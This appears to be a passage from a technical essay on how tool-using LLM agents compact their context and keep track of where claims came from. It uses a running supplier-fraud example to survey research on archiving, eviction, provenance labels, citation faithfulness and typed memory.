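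In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026), the agent chooses individual tool results to archive after it has read them. It writes a short note to replace each one, and the program stores the exact original. The agent can't archive user messages, so an instruction such as "Do not contact the supplier" would stay in the history word for word.

Franke tested this with GLM-5.3-flash on a debugging task followed by an unrelated programming request. The agent archived 26 results in nine batches, replacing 2.2 million characters of text with notes of about 9,700 characters. Its final request had about 232,000 tokens, compared with 912,000 in a session that kept everything. The estimated cost was about two-thirds lower, even with the discount for repeated text, but the agent took 17% longer. Both sessions passed the debugging task's two tests.

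This comparison is based on one session of each kind. In a second task, archiving saved nothing. In an earlier task, the agent with the archive scored 4 out of 12 for quality, and the agent without it scored 6.

### The earlier transcript as a file

Pointers also work alongside an ordinary summary. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a company's internal agent that compacts its context when it fills 80% of the window. A model writes the summary, and the program then adds the whole earlier context as a file. The agent can read any part of the file or search it for a pattern.

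The program treats other long texts similarly. If a message or tool result exceeds 10,000 tokens, the agent sees only the first 1,000 and gets the rest in a file. For a long email, that preview would normally include the sender and date. After each message, the program also lists the available files and the parts the agent has already read.

Larson reports that this seems to work well but gives no figures, and most of the company's tasks never fill the context window. In the supplier review, a search for "invoices" would bring up the anonymous email, the ledger reading and the agent's own remarks. The agent would still have to work out which of them the summary's sentence came from.

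The program can also do the searching. In *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), it selects parts of the full history again for every request. One block of search results stayed out of an agent's context for seven user turns and came back on the eighth, when the user named six functions that appeared in it. This method doesn't rely on the agent to notice a gap, but it does rely on the request sharing words with the stored text. A user who asks "Can we pay them?" gives the program little to match with an email about fake invoices.

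### Structured eviction

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), a system in which the agent divides its history into episodes of work by calling a special tool at the start and end of each one. A fixed rule then determines which parts of the history to remove. An exploration episode gathers information, and the agent closes it with a description of what it learned. An action episode changes something, such as a file, and the agent opens it with a list of the explorations it relies on.

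When the history exceeds a token budget, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It protects the system prompt, everything before the first episode, all user messages and any episode still open.
2. It picks the oldest closed action. If there is none, it picks the oldest closed exploration on which no remaining action depends.
3. It strips that episode in stages. The agent's reasoning goes first (in explorations only), then search results and directory listings, then file reads and commands with their outputs, and finally the whole episode.
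4. It counts the tokens after each stage and stops as soon as the history fits.

Actions are removed from the history before explorations because their effects persist elsewhere. An edited file, for example, is still on the disk, and the agent can read it again.

Under these rules, the links between episodes seem to matter little, although Semenov and Dorofeev present them as central to the design. No episode depends on an action, so the program removes every closed action before it removes any exploration. The links protect only the explorations that a still-open action depends on.

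They also argue that CWL rules out invented claims by design because no model takes part in the eviction. The eviction itself can't invent claims, but the agent writes the description of each exploration, and this description remains after the program removes the rest. "The September invoices are fake" could therefore remain in the context after the email is gone. The agent at least writes the description soon after reading the evidence, which should be easier than summarising 100,000 tokens at once. But the tool has no field for a source, and CWL has no archive, so the agent can recover the email only if it is still in the mailbox.

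Semenov and Dorofeev tested CWL with GPT-5.4 and a budget of 80,000 tokens. The agent worked through all the tasks of a benchmark in one continuous session. The baseline started a fresh session for every task:

| Benchmark | CWL, one session | Fresh session per task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks in a command line) | 68.25% | 68.40% | 5 |
| SWE Bench Lite (50 bug reports) | 43.00% | 40.00% | 3 |
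| Recovery Bench (recovering from failed work) | 66.80% | 69.75% | 3 |
| LongCLI Bench (long command-line tasks) | 20.00% | 20.00% | 3 |

The differences are within the normal variation between runs. On Terminal Bench, the agent processed over 80 million tokens in one session at a cost of about $55. These results are good evidence that a long history of finished work did no harm, but weak evidence that CWL keeps what an agent needs. The Terminal Bench tasks are independent, so forgetting one does not affect the next, and the shorter benchmarks rarely filled the budget.

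With a budget above 120,000 tokens, costs rose sharply without better results. With a budget of around 50,000, costs fell to as little as a third, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to explore the same code again.

In a case study, Semenov and Dorofeev gave an agent three or four tasks that built on each other in each of three software projects, once with CWL and once with ordinary compaction. CWL cost 23% less. On the Linux kernel, the agent had to write a new function and then connect it to another part of the system. After compaction, it had only a prose description of the function and needed extra searches to find the missing details. With CWL, those details were still in its history.

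CWL didn't do better in every case. Both versions completed the work on the other two projects, and in the final kernel task the agent with CWL got stuck in a loop until a person intervened. The 23% is a rough indication because each method had only one run per project.

### A full record behind every model call

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for building agents, stores the session log separately from the text the model reads. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes the text for each model call as a "compiled view" of the log. The log holds every user message, agent reply, tool call, tool result and error as its own typed event. Before each model call, the software selects events from the log, converts them into messages with the right roles, and adds them to the request.

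ADK keeps large files outside the request under a name and version. The model receives only the name and a short summary, and can load the full file when needed. Afterwards, the file leaves the context by default.

In this design, the log records that one event was an email and another a ledger result, and the model cannot change those labels. However, the model may read only a summary. ADK can ask a model to condense older events, and it adds the result to the log as a new event. The system can then prune the raw events, which Lin presents as an advantage, but a developer who does this loses the originals.

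ADK also has to handle labels when one agent hands a conversation to another. Models recognise only a few roles, so the new agent would take the old agent's messages for its own. ADK can turn those messages into background text that names the agent that wrote them, and it marks or summarises that agent's tool calls. In the supplier review, the new agent might read that Agent B called the invoices fake. That text would show that the claim came from another agent, but not that Agent B got it from an anonymous email.

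A developer can undo this labelling by accident. In a forum post, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a user reports using a template to insert one agent's output into the next agent's system instructions. ADK also adds the same output to the conversation, labelled with the previous agent's name. The next agent then sees the output twice, once with the label and once unlabelled among the developer's own instructions.

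### The supplier review with pointers

In the running example, a shortened history with pointers might look like this on 7 October:

| Line that stays visible | What the agent can fetch | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The September invoices are fake" (inbox, unsigned, 2 October) | The exact email | The agent doesn't open it |
| Two September invoices have no purchase order (saved ledger result, 5 October) | The rows the ledger returned that day | Someone has since added the purchase orders |
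| "Do not contact the supplier" (the user's own message) | Nothing, since the message is still there | The user has since lifted the ban |
| "Perhaps nobody delivered the goods" (the agent's note) | The agent's earlier reasoning | The agent takes its own guess for evidence |

Every line now shows its origin, but the agent may still not open the source. Franke's agent never reopened any of its 26 archived results. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examines nine coding sessions, in which 24 of 61 rereads repeated something the agent had read before a compaction. These figures count rereading that helped the agent continue its work. None of the studies measured how often an agent opens a source to check a claim that already looks complete.

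Agents probably reread the source less often when a summary says "The September invoices are fake", even with a pointer beside it, because that sentence has none of the visible gaps that seemed to prompt rereading in *CliffCompaction*. The safest course may be for the program to require the agent to open the original email before it refuses a payment or reports anyone. Wang and Mannby's agents made far fewer errors when they had to quote or read the original record.

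Reopening a source works best when it is public and stable. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes a 145-round web search in which the agent overlooked two results that held the answer. Twelve models each compacted this history. GPT-5.6 Sol's version included both results, marked the reasoning as unconfirmed, and let the agent verify it in three actions. The other eleven versions didn't name the key article, but agents working from ten of them still found the answer in 9 to 30 actions. An agent could not have recovered a deleted email by searching again.

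The original source can also change. If the agent reruns the ledger query on 7 October, it learns whether the purchase orders exist now, while the saved result shows what the ledger contained on 5 October. Franke's archive deliberately returns the old observation without running the tool again. The agent needs the new result to decide whether to pay, and the saved one to explain why it refused two days earlier.

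Discarding outdated material may not harm the task, but it also removes the record of what the agent knew when it made an earlier decision. *Contexture* (2026) estimates that later tool operations make 64% of the tokens in agents' final histories candidates for removal, for example because the agent has read the same file again. The memory system in *Delivery, Not Storage* handles change better. It attaches notes to files and warns the agent when someone has edited a file since the note was written, which a summary can't do.

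Some results can't be fetched again, such as the output of a service that has gone offline. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a program that copies every tool result into a log and never removes a result from the context if its tool has no way to recover it. The program removes failed calls only after logging them, because an agent that sees no trace of a failed call may assume that nobody tried it. In the supplier review, this would preserve the record that a query to the delivery system had timed out.

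Storing originals creates a privacy problem. The anonymous email may accuse a named employee, and the copy in the agent's archive remains after the company deletes the message from the mailbox. Franke stresses that his archive removes text only from the model's context, not from storage, and that anyone who deploys such a system must account for this when the material is sensitive. If the company also deletes the archived copy, the pointer no longer works, and the agent still has the accusation but can't check it against the email.

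## Can labels travel with the claims?

A label written beside a claim remains useful when the pointer to the source no longer works. An agent that reads "unsigned email, unchecked" next to an accusation knows roughly how much to trust it, even if the email is gone. The hard part is keeping the label each time an agent rewrites the text.

### A record for each claim

Software can store a claim as a record with separate fields instead of a sentence. On 7 October, after two compactions, the record for the allegation in the supplier review might look like this:

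| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The September invoices are fake | The model |
| Quote | "I have heard that the invoices are fake" | The model picks the words, and the software confirms that they occur in the source |
| Source number | Message 14 | The software |
| Source type | Email, unknown sender | The software |
| Date | 2 October | The software |
| Checked | No | The software, after a check it can name |
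| Steps since | Summary 1 (5 October), summary 2 (7 October) | The software |

The quote includes the "I have heard" that is missing from the claim, so a reader who compares the two can see that the source label was lost.

The last field is what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls lineage, the record of a data element's journey. Lineage alone would show that the allegation passed through two summaries, but not that it was unsigned.

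Labels need a separate "checked" field because a claim can have a source and still be wrong. Min and Chen ranked summary entries by the judge's source score and found that it placed correct entries above wrong ones no better than chance. The field should also name the check, for example by the number of the ledger query, because a bare "yes" would itself be a claim without a source.

Some claims will arrive with no known source. *APPA* (2026), a security system that labels the data an agent handles, treats "unknown" as a separate value rather than a middling level of trust, so it ranks neither above "suspicious" nor below "trusted". The system handles unknown data as the worst case until its status is resolved. In the supplier review, "unknown" would be accurate for any washed claim from a summary that predates the records.

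### Labelling on reading, on writing or afterwards

The software can number and label each message as it arrives. It already has the tool name, query, date and exit code, so labeling doesn't require a model's judgment. But each label covers a whole message. If an email quotes an auditor, the label "email" is correct but incomplete. Compaction also deletes the messages, so something still has to connect each sentence in the summary to the message it came from.

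The best time to make that connection is while the compactor writes the summary, because the originals are still available. The memory system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) stores the history in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens. When a page is full, the system writes summary entries and automatically links them to that page, without using a model for the linking. The links are reliable but coarse, since one page could hold both the anonymous email and the ledger result.

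A finer link requires the compactor to state which message each entry came from. Models make mistakes at this even when they only have to copy a label. In the mixed chain that Cao and Dou tested, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, returned all the source fields intact in only 64.6% of cases. The fifth model scored 99.9%, but the score compares each output with what that agent received, so a model that copied a damaged record perfectly would pass. It is safer to have the model cite a message number and the software look up everything else.

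If nobody labelled a text in time, the only option is to label it afterwards by comparing its finished sentences with the stored sources. This requires less change to the agent than any other method, but more guesswork.

### Matching sentences to sources

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe a matching system that runs beside the agent and receives a copy of everything it reads and writes. The agent never waits for it, and compaction can't remove the originals it uses. For each sentence the agent writes, it works as follows:

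1. It turns every word of the sentence and of each input document into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. It then computes the similarity of every pair of words.
2. In each document, it searches for the window, or stretch of text, that best matches the sentence. It starts from several promising places and adjusts the window at random until the score stops improving.
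3. It turns the whole sentence and each document's best window into vectors and measures their similarity.
4. It picks the document with the most similar window, and the sentence inherits that window's source labels.
5. It multiplies the confidence of each inherited label by the similarity, and assigns whatever remains to the model's own knowledge.

The score in step 2 is:

score(w) = average over the words t of the sentence of [ max over the words u in w of cos(t, u) ] × √(length of w)

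The cosine, cos(t, u), measures how similar two words are. As printed, the formula favours long windows, because adding words can't lower the first factor and always raises the second. The search must limit the length in some other way, and Hou and colleagues describe windows about as long as the sentence.

Suppose the similarity between "The September invoices are fake" and the email's wording is 0.9. The sentence would get the label "email" with 90% confidence, and the other 10% would go to the model. Each time a later summary reworded the sentence, the system would multiply the email's share by the new similarity score. After five rewordings at 0.9, the email's share would be 59% and the model's 41%, although the claim came entirely from the email.

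Hou and colleagues tested the system on ten Chinese questions that a model answered from web pages. They compared it with a simpler method that checks each answer sentence against every sentence of the input. The table shows how often each method identified the right type of source (the user's message, the web or the model itself).

| Model that wrote the answers | Best window per document | Every input sentence |
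|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4%, 12 seconds | 41.3%, 206 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.3%, 12 seconds | 50.8%, 209 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.7%, 15 seconds | 57.1%, 355 seconds |

The simpler method did worse because it made more comparisons for longer documents. A web page in the test had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and the user's message had two or three, so the page was far more likely to contain a close match by chance. Choosing one window per document before comparing documents leaves each document with one candidate.

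Even the better method was wrong more than a quarter of the time on average, with only three types to choose from. In longer sessions that Hou and colleagues assembled from the same questions, average accuracy was between 55% and 63%. The method's confidence was also a poor guide to which source was right, differing from its accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average.

The test was small, with reference labels for 71 sentences written by a fourth model, Qwen3.6-35B. A language model suggested the labels and a person reviewed them. It is unclear how these labels carry over to the different sentences that the three models in the table wrote.

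In seven of ten replayed sessions, the system credited the user's question with sentences that should have been credited to a web document. The confusion is understandable, since answers resemble the questions they answer. But this kind of error is especially awkward because it gives outside material the user's authority.

More data wouldn't remove the main objection, which is that resemblance doesn't show where a sentence came from. If the email and an audit entry both call the September invoices fake, small differences in wording determine which one is credited as the source. A conclusion the model drew from two documents may not closely resemble either. *VeriTrail* (2025), on tracing errors through long chains of model outputs, points out that several intermediate texts can together support a claim that none supports alone. One process in that study produced more than 100,000 intermediate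 texts, too many to check one by one, let alone in combination.

### Citations attached to finished answers

In work on question answering, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. For example, a model can state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite any document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the document did not contribute to the statement.

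Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They argue that systems that write the answer first and look for sources in a separate step are unfaithful by design, because the citation can't reflect how the answer arose. Their argument would apply to the citation agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system.

A model that writes its citations along with its answer could be citing the documents it actually used. To test this in Cohere's Command R+, researchers took short phrases from its cited answers, added each to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

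Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

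For documents that the search had returned but the model had not cited, the citation moved in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these documents in 79–90% of cases after the planting, but in 100% of cases without it, because the experimenters had selected documents that the model cited. The same selection may partly explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues measured.

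Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers moved their citations about as often as the original, and one was slightly worse. So rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to teach a model to cite what it used. The test is a little harsh, though, because the altered document contains words from the answer, so a model has some reason to cite it.

A later step can at least test whether the cited text is enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, then gave a model the same question with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

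Their own method, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, and stops when removing any one of them would change the answer. For documents of about 9,000 tokens, removing one sentence at a time from the full text would take over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP uses faster search strategies and costs about as much as the original question.

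This is a much stronger test than resemblance, but it still doesn't identify the cause. If the email and the audit entry would each lead the model to answer that the invoices are fake, BLIP could return either one. BLIP can also look for several such sets, which would at least show that the answer has two possible sources. That matters when an agent is deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

### Typed memory

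A memory store can instead require a source for every claim added to it. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "provenance-role collapse" for two failures of plain-text memory. A system may merge fragments from different sources without justification, or count several mentions of one thing as several things. For example, if a user mentions her first screenplay several times over a few months, an agent may conclude that she has written several screenplays.

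Their system, MEMIR, divides a conversation into pages and then into spans, which are verbatim pieces of text. A model extracts names, times and topics that help with searching, and writes claims. Only claims count as facts. Each claim must satisfy a rule:

∅ ≠ supp(x) ⊆ S

Here supp(x) is the set of spans that support item x, and S is the set of all spans. In words, every claim must link to at least one span of original text. If a search finds a name or a span, the system follows the links from that result to a claim, and discards the result if there is none. The answering model then receives each claim with its supporting spans, its date and a note on whether it answers the question directly or only adds support.

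Jin and colleagues tested the memory system MEMIR on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. With GPT-4.1-mini, MEMIR scored 48.3 on average, compared with 40.7 for SimpleMem, the best of the five other memory systems, and 37.1 for mem0. On questions about contradictions, MEMIR scored 32.3 and the next best system scored 20.6. In one case, the search returned both a plan to meet at 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. MEMIR kept the old plan as background and answered 4 pm.

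The advantage was smaller on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. A judging model rated MEMIR's answers to questions about time at 84.6, against 80.7 for the next best system. But MEMIR scored 70.2 on questions that combine several facts, while the best competitor scored 74.8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning across claims still depends on the answering model and that writing the linked items takes extra computing, but they don't quantify how much.

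These scores measure the answers, not whether the links are right. The rule guarantees that a claim has a link, but not that the linked words support it. It also doesn't grade sources, so "The September invoices are fake" would count as a fact if it linked to the anonymous email. MEMIR would need another field for the kind of source, similar to the typed labels that Zhan and colleagues used to nearly eliminate prohibited actions.

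### One entry, several sources

Summaries save space by combining messages, so many entries have more than one source. For example, the entry "Two September invoices have no purchase order and are fake" combines the ledger's record of missing purchase orders with the email's claim that the invoices are fake. The software can label the entry with all its sources or only the least trusted one.

The set of labels preserves more information than the least trusted label alone, which can be derived from the set but isn't enough to reconstruct it. The set still doesn't show which half of the sentence came from the email. The single label is short and cautious, but it also marks the ledger reading as doubtful.

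Caution becomes expensive as entries merge. Suppose 10% of the items an agent reads are low-trust and scattered at random. If an entry draws on n items, the chance that at least one is low-trust is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With eight items per entry, 57% of entries get the low-trust label. If the next compaction merges every four entries into one, each new entry draws on 32 items and 97% of entries get the label, although 90% of the underlying material is still trustworthy. In practice, low-trust items probably cluster, for example in one email thread, so fewer entries would be affected, but merging would still increase the share labeled low-trust.

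At 97%, the label no longer helps an agent choose between claims. If the agent must ask the user before acting on low-trust information, it will ask about almost everything, or the user will switch the rule off. When every note had the most restrictive label, the agents in AuthMem-Bench did very little of what they were allowed to do.

Keeping sets of source numbers avoids this, but the sets grow. After the second merge, an entry can have 32 source numbers, which take about 64 tokens at two tokens each, probably more than the claim itself. Most readers would also learn little from a list of 32 messages.

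Neither rule handles corroboration well. If the auditors independently confirm what the email alleged, using the least trusted label would make the claim look weaker than if the email had never existed. A claim should take the label of its most trusted source when each source is enough on its own, and of its least trusted source when it needs all of them. For example, "The invoices in the email are the two without purchase orders" needs both the email and the ledger. A record can show the difference by storing "email, or audit" for the confirmed allegation and "email and ledger" for the combined finding. The compactor would then also have to judge how its sources relate.

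Security researchers know well that cautious labels spread. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in its context, a rule the paper calls sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion". If the rule were applied to compaction, one anonymous email among 120 turns would make the whole summary low-trust.

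Software can reduce the spread of labels by removing those of inputs the model didn't use. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 12–14% of inputs never reached the output when ordinary programs called a language model. Their tool, trained on labelled examples, uses the model's attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) to distinguish inputs the model used from those it only read. With a threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels in less than a quarter of a second per call. Asking a second model to judge takes about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds per input.

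The gain is small if an entry uses most of its eight items. If 13% of the items go unused and the tool finds half of those, the share of low-trust entries falls from 57% to about 54%. The tool would have many more labels to remove if the software started from the labels of all 120 turns, because a single entry probably uses only a few of those turns. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test summaries.

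A more direct remedy is to have agents combine fewer sources at a time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems, in which agents search the web and pass notes to an orchestrator that writes a cited report. Agents that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agent that wrote notes from several searches made them in 71%. The mistakes included invented content and missing or incomplete citations, such as a sentence that draws on two sources but names only one.

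When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the combined notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Citation precision, which measures whether citations are apt, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. An instruction not to use information without citations raised the share of supported claims by about as much. The gain on that measure is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, and the automatic judge behind the error rates agreed with human annotators on 76% of sentences.

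For the supplier review, this suggests two entries instead of one, with the ledger as the source for the missing purchase orders and the email as the source for the allegation. The summary gets a little longer, but both labels stay exact.

### When the label is wrong

A wrong label can do more damage than a missing one, because it gives the agent a reason to stop checking where a claim came from. In the earlier example, 70% of the notes that call invoices fake come from emails (fraud 25% likely) and 30% come from audits (fraud 92% likely). Labels let the agent pick out the audit notes and report those suppliers, since 92% is above the 80% threshold for reporting. But the agent will also report a supplier when an email is wrongly labeled "audit", even though fraud is only 25% likely.

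If the labeller confuses the two sources 5% of the time in each direction, 32 out of 100 notes get the label "audit", and three or four of those are really emails. The probability of fraud given an "audit" label is then about 84%, so reporting is still justified on average. With an error rate of 27.5%, about the same as the better LMLineage method in its own test, nearly half of the "audit" labels would be wrong and the probability would drop to 60%. The label supports a report only if the labeller is right at least about 92% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why matching claims to sources after the fact is too weak a basis for an accusation, though it can help find the passage a person should read.

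The most dangerous errors come from fields that the model writes but the agent treats as official. The software should therefore fill in every field it already has the data for, as in the table for the allegation. The model still has to word the claim, choose the quote and cite the message number, but the software can search the cited message, here message 14, for the quote. If the compactor cited the ledger result by mistake, the search won't find the quote.

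The search can't detect a quote that leaves out important context. "The invoices are fake" occurs word for word in the email, just after "I have heard that". Hirsch and colleagues found such missing context in 4% and 6% of the excerpts that two of the systems took from web pages. Extending each quote to the full sentence would restore the missing words in this example, but not a doubt expressed a paragraph earlier.

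The source number must also lead back to the original. In one of the systems Hirsch and colleagues studied, the final report sometimes cited the number of another agent's notes instead of a web page. A summary that cites the previous summary has the same defect. The reader would have to follow the chain back to the original, which is possible only if the program has kept every link.

Full records would make summaries much longer. If the record for the allegation takes about 80 tokens, a summary with 40 entries needs about 3,200 tokens for records of that length, roughly five times the length of an average summary written with Pi's prompt. A short tag such as "unsigned email, unchecked, 14" takes about eight tokens, or 320 for the whole summary. The software can keep the other fields outside the context and supply them when the agent asks. The tag has to include the type of source and whether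 anyone checked the claim, not just the number. If the software can't establish the source, the tag should read "unknown" so that the agent has a reason to ask.
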